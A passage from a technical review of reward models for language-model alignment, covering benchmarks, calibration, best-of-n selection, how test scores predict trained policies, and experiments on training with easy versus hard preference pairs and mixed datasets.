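Ordinary pairwise accuracy can't reveal this problem, because a test pair with two correct answers has no right label. A high overall score doesn't guarantee good handling of ties either. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averages 78.2% on RewardBench 2 but only 72.9% on its Ties subset. A 70-billion-parameter reward model that Malik and colleagues trained averages 76.0% and gets 88.3% on Ties.

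### MRMBench looks inside the reward model

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) test reward models on single responses instead of pairs. They freeze a reward model and train a small classifier to predict a human rating from the model's final representation of a response. Their test, MRMBench, covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

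The easy half has two classes of responses, such as harmful and harmless. The hard half adds a class in between, such as slightly harmful, so the classifier must make finer distinctions. The best 8-billion-parameter model in the main comparison, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, averages 79.6% on the easy half and 67.0% on the hard half. A baseline built on the same language model gets 75.2% and 62.0%.

The drop between the halves overstates how hard fine distinctions are, because guessing among three equally common classes succeeds less often than guessing between two. The drop is also uneven. GPM's accuracy falls from 72.6% to 51.5% on correctness but rises slightly on helpfulness. Some high scores may mean little. Five quite different reward models all score exactly 90.9% on the easy complexity task, as they would if each classifier gave every response the more common label.

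A reward model can also represent a property without rewarding it. A classifier might find correctness in the representation even though the final layer gives it almost no weight. The reward model would then score well on MRMBench but give the policy almost no reward for being correct.

### The highest published scores

| Test | Highest score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat-Hard section | 91.4% | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B |
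| RM-Bench, all comparisons | 96.0% | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M |
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 93.5% | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M |
| RewardBench 2, all sections | 86.5% | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M |
| RewardBench 2, Ties section | 90.6% | LMUnit-llama3.1-70b |
| JudgeBench, standard inputs | 86.2% | o3-mini, high effort |
| JudgeBench, customised setup | 93.1% | OpenRS with Qwen3.5-27B |
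| MRMBench, hard half | 67.0% | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B |

These are the highest scores in the comparisons discussed here, but higher ones may exist. The 40M version of Skywork-Reward-V2 averages 97.8% over RewardBench's four sections, so its Chat-Hard score must be at least 91% and is probably higher than the one in the table. Its RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 scores date from July 2025, and neither Chen and colleagues' comparison of June 2026 nor one from September 2026 lists higher scores. None of the comparisons includes the strongest language models of late 2026, which would probably do well on JudgeBench in particular.

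The top model on RewardBench 2 has its lowest score in instruction following, at 67.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores lower in that section (61.9%) but higher in maths (89.8% against 83.1%).

### Calibration

Multiplying every reward by five doesn't change how responses are ranked, so pairwise accuracy stays the same. But a reward gap of 0.2 becomes a gap of 1, which raises the predicted chance that the better-scored response wins from 55% to 73%. Calibration measures whether these predicted chances match the actual win rates. When a well-calibrated reward model gives responses a 73% chance of winning, they win about 73% of the time.

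Calibration suits close pairs because it doesn't require a single correct answer. If 60% of people prefer response A, a reward model can't exceed 60% accuracy against their individual votes, but a prediction of 60% is perfectly calibrated. Calibration can't replace accuracy, however, because if a test presents the responses in random order, a reward model that always gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred is well calibrated even though it can't tell any of them apart.

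*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model is less accurate when it is less certain, which is a weaker property than calibration. The paper's model draws 32 possible scores for each response instead of giving one. If the scores for two responses overlap a lot, the model is uncertain which is better. On the helpfulness pairs of RMB, another test of reward models, accuracy was 80.8%. It rose to 88.1% when the researchers left out the most uncertain 30% of pairs, which implies about 64% accuracy on those pairs.

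The model can therefore identify many of the pairs on which it is unreliable. Leaving out pairs with small reward gaps might give similar results with an ordinary reward model. The spread of scores is somewhat related to how much human raters disagree, though. The sampled scores formed separate clusters for 38% of responses whose human helpfulness ratings were within one point of each other, and for 63% of responses that received both low and high ratings.

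Huo and colleagues used a related signal while training a policy. They ignored the reward for any response whose representation was far from the typical representations for all six qualities in MRMBench. The resulting policy beat its starting point in 62.5% of comparisons, against 57.3% with ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random. Each figure comes from one training run, but the results suggest that knowing when to distrust a reward model is useful in practice.

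### Picking the best of several responses

In best-of-$n$ selection, a language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, so the result depends on the top of the ranking. A reward model can order nine poor responses perfectly and still fail by giving the highest score to a tenth response that is worse than the best of the nine.

The diffusion reward model got 80.8% of RMB's helpfulness pairs right, but only 65.7% of the items in which the preferred response had to score higher than every other candidate. Wang and colleagues also found that some reward models stopped improving, or got worse, as the number of candidates grew. With more candidates, a reward model has more chances to find a good response but also more chances to overrate a bad one.

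A best-of-$n$ test can compare judges only if the candidates differ. Chen and colleagues had judges pick from ten answers to each of a set of school maths problems. An ordinary language model judge picked a correct answer 97.7% of the time and *Skill-RM* 97.8%. Because some problems had no correct answer among the ten, the highest possible score was 97.9%, and both judges were too close to it for a useful comparison.

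Ranking a whole list can reveal weaknesses that the standard tests miss. IF-RewardBench tests how well a judge ranks several responses by how closely they follow instructions. It scores the ranking with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model scores 0.13, which means it orders about 57% of pairs correctly. *Skill-RM* scores 0.52, or about 76% of pairs, although the two are less than a point apart on RewardBench 2. *Skill-RM* used material written for instruction following in this test, but its underlying language model scored 0.41 on its own.

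### How well the tests predict the trained policy

Developers want to know which reward model will produce the best policy, but training a policy with each candidate is expensive. Several teams have checked whether a reward model's test scores predict how good the resulting policy will be. Many used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

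| Test | Use of the reward model | Reward models compared | Correlation with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | PPO | 4 | 0.21 |
| RM-Bench | PPO | 4 | 0.55 |
| MRMBench, hard half | PPO | 10 | Above 0.8 for each quality |
| RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | 113 | 0.87 |

The evidence for RM-Bench is weaker than it appears in the table. Liu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07, which matches a calculation with twelve data points, counting each of the four reward models once for maths, once for code and once for safety. But results from the same reward model aren't independent, and with only four independent points, a correlation of 0.55 would have a p-value of 0.45. The researchers also used hard accuracy for maths and safety but normal accuracy for code, because code tends to have a uniform style. Using a different measure for code gave them more ways to find a correlation.

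Huo and colleagues' ten reward models differed only in the amount of training data, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, and in which of two language models they started from. More data and a larger model would probably improve both the policy and the reward model's score on almost any test. The high correlations therefore don't show that MRMBench could be used to choose between two reward models trained on the same amount of data but a different mix of easy and hard pairs.

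The RewardBench 2 result is based on far more reward models, but it concerns selection. When Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for PPO, the benchmark scores were only useful for identifying the poor ones. Reward models that scored between 49.8% and 68.5% produced policies of about the same quality. Malik and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that a policy can learn slowly from a reward model that ranks its responses correctly if the scores vary too little.

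Comparisons of only a few reward models can contradict the general pattern. Wang and colleagues trained policies with three reward models. Their own reward model produced the best policy, followed by FsfairX and then ArmoRM, but RewardBench 2 ranks ArmoRM first. JudgeBench and RMB rank the three in the same order as the policies, though a random ranking would do so one time in six. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) examined three tests of how well reward models adapt to individual users. The best test had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-$n$ results and 0.37 with PPO results. All the published rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if six reward models were compared. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.8 could be due to chance.

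Who labels the test also seems to matter. *Cheems* (2025) compared 26 reward models by having each pick the best of 32 responses. A test with human labels predicted the results better than RewardBench, RMB or versions of the same test labelled by GPT-4o. Human labels are noisy on close pairs, but independent errors mostly shrink the gaps between reward models' scores, while a judge with a consistent bias can change their ranking.

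The largest failures in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments came from mismatches between the reward model and the PPO setup, not from the difficulty of the test. Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they started from a different version of Llama than the policy did. Policies were also worse when the reward model had trained on a different mix of prompts from the mix used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own starting model instead of downloading the reward model.

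## Experiments that train on easy pairs, hard pairs or both

Several teams have trained models on the easy and hard parts of the same data and compared the results. Experiments on reward models are the most directly relevant, although some teams judge a reward model only by the policy trained with it.

### Reward models trained on easy pairs

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues measure a pair's difficulty by the gap between its two responses' rewards under an oracle, a reward model assumed to score every response by its true quality. Easier pairs consistently worked better than harder ones, both for reward models and for two ways of training a policy. The advantage was largest for small base models and persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. The easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat the full dataset with a fifth of the training compute.

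If the oracle also supplies the labels, none of them is wrong, so label noise can't be the whole reason that training on hard pairs works less well. But the labels don't record the size of the difference, so a response that is better by 0.01 gets the same label as one that is better by 5. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes the two rewards apart in both cases, and the reward model learns to exaggerate tiny differences. Human annotators would split their votes on the closer pair, which would keep its reward gap small.

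Lin and colleagues also got better results from easy pairs, using human labels. They trained a reward model on about 120,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, ranked the pairs by its absolute reward gap, and trained new reward models on the pairs with the widest gaps. They then used each reward model to train a policy with PPO, and GPT-4 compared the policy's responses with the chosen responses in the test set. The table shows the best win rate that each method reached at any subset size:

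| Base model | All pairs | Random subset | Widest gaps | Share kept by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

Picking the best subset size after seeing the results inflates the win rates for both kinds of subset. Each win rate also comes from only 512 prompts, so its margin of error is 3 to 4 points. The gains of about 10 points for the two 7B models are probably still real.

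However, the filtered reward models ranked 1,000 test pairs only about as accurately as models trained on random subsets. Filtering did raise the paper's "calibrated accuracy", which is the average chance of winning that the reward model gives to the chosen response. This figure can rise without any real improvement. If a reward model ranks 70% of pairs correctly and the two rewards in every pair differ by 1 point, its calibrated accuracy is 59%. Doubling every reward raises that to 65%. The ranking hasn't changed, but the model's calibration is worse because it now gives an 88% chance of winning to the responses it ranks higher, which win 70% of the time.

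Wider reward gaps could also explain the better policies. PPO maximises reward minus a penalty for KL divergence, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty's coefficient. Unless the training code rescales rewards, the filtered reward models may have let the policy move further from its starting point. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence would test this.

Lin and colleagues report their most damaging result for hard pairs in a footnote. When they instead kept the pairs with the smallest gaps, the reward models' accuracy fell below 50%. Random labels would give about 50%, so many of these labels must have been wrong by the test set's standard. The measure of difficulty may be partly responsible, because the model that ranked the pairs had already trained on the same labels. When a label contradicts the pattern in the rest of the data, training pulls that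 pair's gap up from a negative value towards zero, so wrong labels would collect among the smallest gaps.

### Reward models trained on the hardest pairs

Qi and colleagues did the opposite. They ranked pairs by the signed implicit reward gap of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had been through DPO, and kept the lowest 10%. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model on those pairs. They repeated this for SHP, a set of 385,000 human preferences, and for three datasets with synthetic labels, including UltraFeedback. The table averages their RewardBench results over the four datasets:

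| RewardBench category | All pairs | Random 10% | Hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80.1% | 78.8% | 82.6% |
| Chat-Hard | 65.2% | 61.3% | 69.1% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 76.9% | 80.9% |
| Reasoning | 71.9% | 65.9% | 63.9% |
| Overall | 74.4% | 71.2% | 73.7% |

According to the paper, training on the hardest tenth of pairs beat training on the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases. But in its table of reward models, the hardest tenth won only 11 of 20 comparisons (55%) and had a higher overall score only on SHP. Against a random tenth, which is the same amount of data, the hardest tenth won on all four datasets, by 2.5 points on average.

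Compared with training on the full dataset, training on the hardest tenth raised the Chat-Hard score by 4 points but lowered the reasoning score by 8. Most of the loss in reasoning comes from using less data, since training on a random tenth also lowered it by 6 points. Choosing hard pairs made the result slightly worse, although one might expect it to help with reasoning, the category whose paired responses Xie and colleagues found to be closest together in a reward model's final layer.

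The signed gap could explain this. Near-copies tend to have gaps close to zero, so they rank behind every pair in which the model scores the rejected response well above the chosen one. If the model scores the rejected response higher in more than 10% of pairs, those pairs fill the whole selection and most near-copies are left out. This is plausible for UltraFeedback, because the reward model that Djuhera and colleagues used scored the rejected response higher in 20% to 30% of the pairs in each of their general datasets.

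Pairs with the very lowest gaps also seem to be poor training data. A reward model trained on the lowest 5% of SHP, about 19,000 pairs, scored 62.8% overall. Adding the next 5% raised the score to 70.6%, and it peaked at 71.1% with the lowest 15%, compared with 70.1% for all the data. A shortage of pairs is unlikely to explain the low score, because training on only 7,700 selected pairs from the Skywork dataset gave a score of 75.9%.

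Qi and colleagues also tried their method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF). Training on the hardest tenth of the pairs gave a RewardBench score of 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for a random tenth and 71.1% for the full dataset. This is hard to reconcile with the result below 50% that Lin and colleagues got from training on the pairs with the smallest gaps, or with Wang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 disagreed with most labels that had strongly negative gaps. Lin and Wang's teams tested on held-out pairs from HH-RLHF instead. Lin and colleagues also ranked the pairs with a model that had trained on them, while Qi and colleagues used an existing model from another project.

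The choice of existing model matters much less. When Qi and colleagues ranked the Skywork pairs with either of two other aligned models, the overall score changed by only about a point.

### Easy pairs first, hard pairs later

A curriculum presents easy examples before hard ones. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this for reward models in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, controlling difficulty by how they made the pairs. For an easy pair, they prompted a model for a good response and a bad one, and labelled the good one as better. For a hard pair, they sampled two responses without this guidance and had Llama 3.3 70B choose the better one. Medium pairs combined a guided response with an unguided one.

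They trained reward models of three sizes, always on the same number of pairs, and used each one for PPO. GPT-4o then compared the trained policy with its starting point. These are the average win rates over three tasks:

| Base model | Easy pairs only | Hard pairs only | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 82.3% | 83.0% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84.7% | 87.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.3% | 91.3% | 96.0% |

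Hard pairs alone did slightly better than easy pairs alone, the reverse of what Wibisono and colleagues found. But the two sets differ in more than difficulty. The hard pairs are ordinary samples, so in some of them one response is clearly better than the other, and they resemble what the policy will write during PPO. Half the responses in the easy pairs come from a model that was set up to write badly.

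Order had a much larger effect. When the researchers reversed the curriculum, the average win rate fell to 79.3% for the 2B model and 81.0% for the 8B model, about 12 points below the easy-to-hard order. Putting the four stages in a random order gave 84.0% and 86.0%. But the easy-to-hard curriculum also ends on ordinary samples, while the reversed one ends on artificial pairs. If the last stage has the most influence, ending on ordinary samples could explain the gain just as well as the gradual rise in difficulty. Testing this would require curricula that differ in their early stages but end on the same pairs.

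In *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of pair to train a judge of generated video with sound. Each of their 4,390 easy pairs contained one clip from a weak generator and one from a stronger generator. A judge trained only on these might learn to recognise the weak generator, so they added hard pairs, each made of two clips from the same generator and prompt. In pilot studies of 200 pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 80% of the easy-stage pairs but only 60% of the hard ones. They therefore had people label all 9,146 hard pairs.

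The judge writes out its reasons, so it also needed worked examples. Gemini wrote them, and the researchers kept only the 4,436 that reached the human verdict and gave the preferred clip a higher score on every aspect the annotator had cited. This filter probably removed many of the most debatable pairs, so the judge mostly imitated examples of hard pairs that Gemini could get right. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the judge for agreeing with the human annotations.

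Unlike most teams, they tested easy and near-equal pairs separately:

| Test pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 400 easy pairs | 63.3% | 76.3% |
| 250 near-equal pairs | 54.8% | 66.0% |
| 500 pairs from generators not used in training | 55.0% | 63.4% |

The 11-point gain on near-equal pairs is almost as large as the gain on easy pairs, and too large to be chance. But the baseline model had none of this training, so the comparison can't show how much the hard pairs contributed.

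### DPO on easy and hard pairs

Most experiments on difficulty train a policy with DPO, so their evidence about reward models is indirect. Many use AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the policy's answers to 805 prompts against GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The benchmark reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

Gao and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets. They used all the pairs in random order, all the pairs from easy to hard, or only the easiest 50% or 60%. In the easy-to-hard runs, performance declined once training reached the hardest pairs. Training on only the easiest pairs in random order worked about as well as training on the sorted data, so the researchers attribute most of the benefit to leaving out hard pairs. Their final method, which keeps the easiest half of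 UltraFeedback, raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama 3 8B.

Pang and colleagues tested Gao and colleagues' method of dropping hard pairs, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and got a different result. For Llama 3 8B, the raw win rate rose from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the advantage disappeared after correcting for length, with the length-controlled rate falling from 9.4% to 8.9%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to produce longer responses.

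Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs is only a weak test for mislabelling, because if 30% of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would make 70% wrong. A more convincing test reversed labels only where a separate reward model, ArmoRM, scored the rejected response higher. This raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama 3, far less than dropping the pairs did.

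The order of training pairs alone made a difference in another DPO experiment. In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), models trained with two curricula that divide training into stages by difficulty scored 8.28 and 8.48 on MT-Bench, which rates answers out of 10. Filling the same stages at random gave 8.08.

Pang and colleagues split UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two responses' ratings and trained Llama 3 8B on 5,000 pairs from each. Performance declined steadily from the easy group to the hard one. They also set aside the 7,387 hardest pairs, those with a rating difference below 0.5, and ran DPO on the rest of the dataset. They then trained the model just to imitate the chosen response in each of the hardest pairs.

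This raised the length-controlled win rate from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%, and the raw rate from 16.8% to 36.7%. But on Arena-Hard, another set of difficult prompts, the same model scored 16.6%, compared with 20.4% for ordinary DPO. Imitation also helped only when used for relatively few pairs. The length-controlled rate fell to 6.5% when it was used for 18,653 pairs, and to 3.8% with 30,653.

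Imitation doesn't use the rejected response, so this result provides little evidence about whether the preference in a hard pair is useful. If both responses are good, imitating either one will help, and a wrong label does almost no harm. A reward model can't benefit in this way because it learns only from the comparison.

### Likelihood displacement

Pang and colleagues suggest that hard pairs harm DPO through likelihood displacement, in which training makes both the chosen and the rejected response less likely. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy can reach a gap of 0.3 by making the chosen response 20 times as likely and leaving the rejected one unchanged, or by making the chosen response a seventh as likely and the rejected one about 150 times less likely. In the second case, the lost probability goes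 to other responses, which may be worse than either.

The gradients show when this happens. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_c - g_r$, so the log probability of the chosen response changes in proportion to

$$g_c\cdot(g_c-g_r)=\lVert g_c\rVert^2-g_c\cdot g_r.$$

The chosen response's log probability falls if the two responses' gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is longer. Suppose the gradients point in exactly the same direction, with lengths of 1 for the chosen response and 1.2 for the rejected one. The chosen response's log probability then changes by −0.20 units and the rejected one's by −0.24. The gap grows by 0.04, so the loss falls even though the policy has become less likely to write the better response. This is a particular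 risk when the two responses are nearly identical, because similar texts tend to have similar gradients.

Reward models don't have this problem, because their scores are not probabilities and only the differences between scores matter. So if some pairs harm DPO by causing displacement, that is not a reason to exclude them from a reward model's training data.

It isn't clear that displacement explains Pang and colleagues' results either. Their hard pairs have similar ratings but not necessarily similar texts. When they measured similarity with an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers, the two responses tended to be further apart in pairs with smaller rating differences. They also tested several remedies for displacement on the full dataset. One, DPOP, penalises the policy whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than it was at the start. Others add a loss term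 for imitating the chosen response or remove the pairs most likely to cause displacement. All scored lower than ordinary DPO, with length-controlled win rates between 4.3% and 8.1%. Poor tuning might explain the low scores, but nothing in these results suggests that displacement was the main obstacle.

### Rules that choose pairs between the extremes

Some selection rules avoid both the closest pairs and the most lopsided ones. Xiao and colleagues (2025) sample many responses to each prompt and keep the best as the chosen response. They found that pairing it with the worst gave poorer results as the number of samples grew, and that a rejected response about two standard deviations below the average reward worked better. If rewards are normally distributed, the best and worst of 100 samples lie about 2.5 standard deviations above and below the average, so the rule narrows the gap between the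 chosen and rejected responses from 5.0 to 4.5 standard deviations. With 16 samples, the worst is only about 1.8 below the average, and the rule changes little. It mainly excludes failures so extreme that the policy can learn little from them.

The distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), also from 2025, divides the reward gap by a measure of how different the two texts are. A high value means that the texts differ greatly in quality but little in other ways. A correct program and a copy with a serious bug would score high, though a rule based on textual distance alone would classify them as a hard pair.

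Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, combine two kinds of gap into a metric called alignment potential. The explicit gap comes from a separate reward model and serves as the target, while the implicit gap measures how far the policy already separates the responses. Alignment potential is the distance from the implicit gap to the explicit one. A pair with an explicit gap of 3 has a potential of 2.8 if its implicit gap is 0.2, but only 0.1 if its implicit gap is 2.9. A pair with an explicit gap of 0.3 and an implicit gap of 0.2 also has a potential of 0.1.

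The metric therefore gives higher scores to pairs that are easy for a good judge but that the policy has not yet learned. Selecting pairs this way outperformed earlier metrics across several base models and training objectives. The distinction between judge and policy also means that advice to choose large gaps and advice to choose small ones can both be right, if the first refers to the judge's gap and the second to the policy's.

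### The experiments side by side

The effects in this table are differences in percentage points unless stated otherwise. The last four rows concern DPO.

| Study | Difficulty measure | Labels | Model size | Training pairs | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wibisono and colleagues | Oracle's reward gap | Oracle reward model | Several sizes | Easiest 20% | Performance after training | Often equal to or better than all pairs |
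| Lin and colleagues | Absolute gap of a model trained on the same pairs | Human | 3B and 7B | Widest 40–60% of about 120,000 | Win rate after PPO | +5 to +11 over all pairs |
| Qi and colleagues | Signed implicit gap of an existing model | Human or synthetic | 2B | Hardest 10% of 61,000–385,000 | RewardBench | −0.7 against all pairs, +2.5 against random |
| *Curriculum-RLAIF* | How the pair was made | Llama 3.3 70B, or set by the prompts | 2B to 32B | Equal numbers in each run | Win rate after PPO | Hard only: +1 to +3 over easy only. Easy to hard: +5 to +8 over hard only |
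| *VA-Judger* | Different generators or the same one | AI for easy pairs, human for hard | Qwen3-Omni | 4,390 easy, then 4,436 hard | Human preferences | +13 on easy pairs, +11 on near-equal pairs, against no training |
| Gao and colleagues | Validation loss | GPT-4 | 7B and 8B | Easiest half of about 61,000 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | +7 to +12 over all pairs |
| Pang and colleagues, groups by difficulty | Rating difference | GPT-4 | 8B | 5,000 per group | AlpacaEval 2 | Steady decline from easy to hard |
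| Pang and colleagues, imitation | Rating difference | GPT-4 | 7B and 8B | About 61,000, with 7,387 for imitation | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | +3 to +5 over ordinary DPO |
| Qi and colleagues, DPO | Signed implicit gap of an existing model | Human or synthetic | 8B | Hardest 10% of 61,000–385,000 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | +0.9 over all pairs, +1.1 over random |

### Why the results conflict

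Studies conflict partly because they define difficulty differently. Pang and colleagues' method had a length-controlled win rate of 14.4% when they measured difficulty by rating differences, 8.8% by the distance between texts and 7.1% by the gap between a reward model's scores. Some studies use "hard" to describe problems rather than preference pairs, so their results don't show which pairs to keep. For example, *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) recommends training on reasoning problems that a model usually fails but occasionally solves, and reports gains of more than 30 points over training on easy problems in some settings.

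Gao and colleagues recommend training on easy pairs, while Qi and colleagues recommend hard ones. Their definitions of difficulty can't explain the disagreement, because both measures rank pairs in the same order for any one model. The amount of data they kept explains more. Qi and colleagues gave every selection method 10% of the pairs, and their version of Gao and colleagues' method scored slightly below a random 10% on UltraFeedback. Gao and colleagues had already found that keeping too few easy pairs works poorly, and they kept half. In DPO on UltraFeedback, Qi and colleagues' hardest 10% only matched the full dataset, at 18.4%. The hardest 10% could therefore beat the easiest 10% while the easiest half beats both.

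Label noise makes hard pairs less useful, as the drop in Gemini's agreement with people from 80% to 60% suggests. It can also distort the measure of difficulty. If GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback are unreliable, some of the pairs that Pang and colleagues count as close may not be. But noise doesn't fully explain why easy pairs do better, since they also did better when Wibisono and colleagues used an oracle.

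The evidence that a model's capacity affects which pairs help it most is stronger but not consistent. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on a dataset of 7,000 pairs, adding pairs from easy to hard. The 3B model did best with the easiest 64% of the pairs, rising to 81% for the 14B model. Wibisono and colleagues also found that small models benefited most from easy pairs. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, the advantage of hard pairs over easy ones was smallest for the 2B model, but it was larger for the 8B model than for the 32B one. The clearest exception is Qi and colleagues' reward model, which has only 2 billion parameters but still learned more from the hardest tenth of the data than from a random tenth.

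Larger models also produce pairs with fewer wrong labels, which complicates comparisons across model sizes. Lin, Li and colleagues assumed that responses written under good guidance beat unguided ones, which in turn beat responses written under bad guidance. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted these assumptions in 11% to 15% of cases when the 2B model wrote the responses, but in only 1% to 3% when the 32B model did. A small reward model may therefore do worse on its medium pairs because more of them are mislabeled, not because it lacks capacity.

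The mix of pairs in the test set can also determine which training set scores higher. Suppose 80% of the test pairs are easy and 20% are close. If training on hard pairs raises accuracy on the close pairs by 5 points and lowers it on the easy ones by 2, overall accuracy falls by 0.6 points. A developer who saw only the overall score would drop the hard pairs, even if the reward model were mainly used to choose between two good responses. Win rates after PPO or DPO obscure such trade-offs further, because they combine the effects of the reward signal, the training algorithm and response length.

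Of the experiments in the table, only *VA-Judger* reports a separate score for responses of nearly equal quality. Qi and colleagues' reasoning scores are the closest to a test on near-copies, and they were lowest after training on the hardest tenth of pairs. Lin, Li and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model was much less accurate on pairs whose annotators were unsure. None of these experiments includes the comparison needed to find out whether hard pairs teach finer distinctions. That would mean training one reward model on easy pairs and another on the same number of hard pairs, then testing both on close pairs with reliable labels.

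## Mixing data sources and tasks

Most experiments on easy and hard pairs rank the pairs within one dataset. Developers usually combine several datasets, so the value of a pair depends on what the model already learns from the other pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares 39 reward models, each trained on a different public dataset, with one trained on all 39 datasets together. The best single-dataset model averaged 69.4% over seven benchmarks, and the model trained on the combination averaged 68.9%.

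### Repetition, coverage and conflicting standards

Some of the extra pairs are duplicates, because public datasets include pairs from one another. A second annotator who prefers the same response adds evidence, but a copy of the first annotator's label only makes training count that label twice, even if it is wrong.

Some pairs help because they cover something the rest of the dataset lacks. In November 2025, Djuhera and colleagues compared five public datasets by training eight language models on each with DPO and averaging their scores over 14 benchmarks. TuluDPO produced the highest average for all eight models. The researchers then combined pairs from all five datasets into a mixture called UltraMix. Its first version had 170,000 pairs with well-written prompts, high-scoring chosen responses, and labels that matched the scores of the reward model FsfairX. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 54.2%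 when trained on this version, barely above the 54.0% it averaged with TuluDPO, and it did worse on programming and instruction following.

The filters had removed many requests for information and many reasoning problems. Adding 17,000 maths and programming pairs raised the average to 55.4%. Adding 3,000 information and reasoning pairs that had failed the original filter, and whose prompts were only of average quality, raised it to 56.0%. These pairs improved the average for all eight models, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. They would probably have added less to TuluDPO, which already has many similar pairs. The final mixture is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and beat it on every model, though these were all DPO policies, not reward models.

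Labels from different sources can also follow different standards. One dataset in the Skywork comparison contains 100,000 votes from Arena, a website where users choose between two chatbots' answers. The reward model trained on it scored 69.4% on a test of Arena votes, the highest of any dataset, but only 58.4% on RM-Bench. Another model, trained on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, scored 41.9% on the Arena test, which is worse than guessing. The harmlessness labels favour the less harmful reply, while Arena users mostly chose the more useful one.

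Suppose two sources contain pairs that differ only in whether the response ends with a safety warning. Annotators prefer the warning 90% of the time in the first source and 20% of the time in the second. A reward model trained on the first source learns to score the response with the warning 2.2 higher, and one trained on the second learns to score it 1.4 lower. If the sources are mixed equally, annotators prefer the warning in 55% of the comparisons and the gap in scores shrinks to 0.2. The reward model then scores the two responses almost equally, though most annotators in each group agreed with one another. With nine pairs from the first source for every one from the second, the gap is 1.6 in favour of the warning. The model can learn both standards only if something in the text, such as the type of prompt, shows which one applies.

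### Helpfulness data in a safety reward model

In 2023, this conflict led Meta to train separate helpfulness and safety reward models for Llama 2, but it still mixed their data. Meta trained the helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness comparisons, plus samples from its safety data and from public datasets. It trained the safety model on 90% safety data, including Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, and 10% helpfulness data. The helpfulness data helped the safety model most on pairs in which both responses were safe.

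In Meta's safety comparisons, both responses were safe in 47% of pairs, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the chosen one was safe in 18%. Annotators choose by safety when only one response is safe, but when both are safe, the responses are close in safety and annotators have to use other criteria.

For example, a user might ask what to do with leftover antibiotics. One response says to take them to a pharmacy, and the other says only to handle medicines carefully. A reward model that has learned to detect harm might score the two almost equally. Helpfulness data can teach it to value a usable answer, even if the pairs in that data aren't close. Some close pairs may therefore be hard for a reward model because few of its training pairs differ in the quality that separates the responses, and easy pairs from another source could fix that.

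Meta's accuracy figures weakly support this explanation. On the closest safety pairs, the helpfulness model came within 0.8 points of the safety model, but both models' accuracy was close to chance.

### From 378,000 pairs to 80,000

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, collected 378,000 pairs from seven public datasets and cut them to about 80,000. They compared both sets with an earlier public mixture of 700,000 pairs, using two base models. The scores are from RewardBench:

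| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, overall | Llama 3.1 8B, Chat-Hard | Gemma 2 27B, overall | Gemma 2 27B, Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier mixture, 700,000 pairs | 86.9% | 67.3% | 88.1% | 71.7% |
| Unfiltered Skywork set, 378,000 pairs | 91.8% | 84.5% | 92.6% | 87.5% |
| Filtered Skywork set, about 80,000 pairs | 92.5% | 87.3% | 93.8% | 91.4% |

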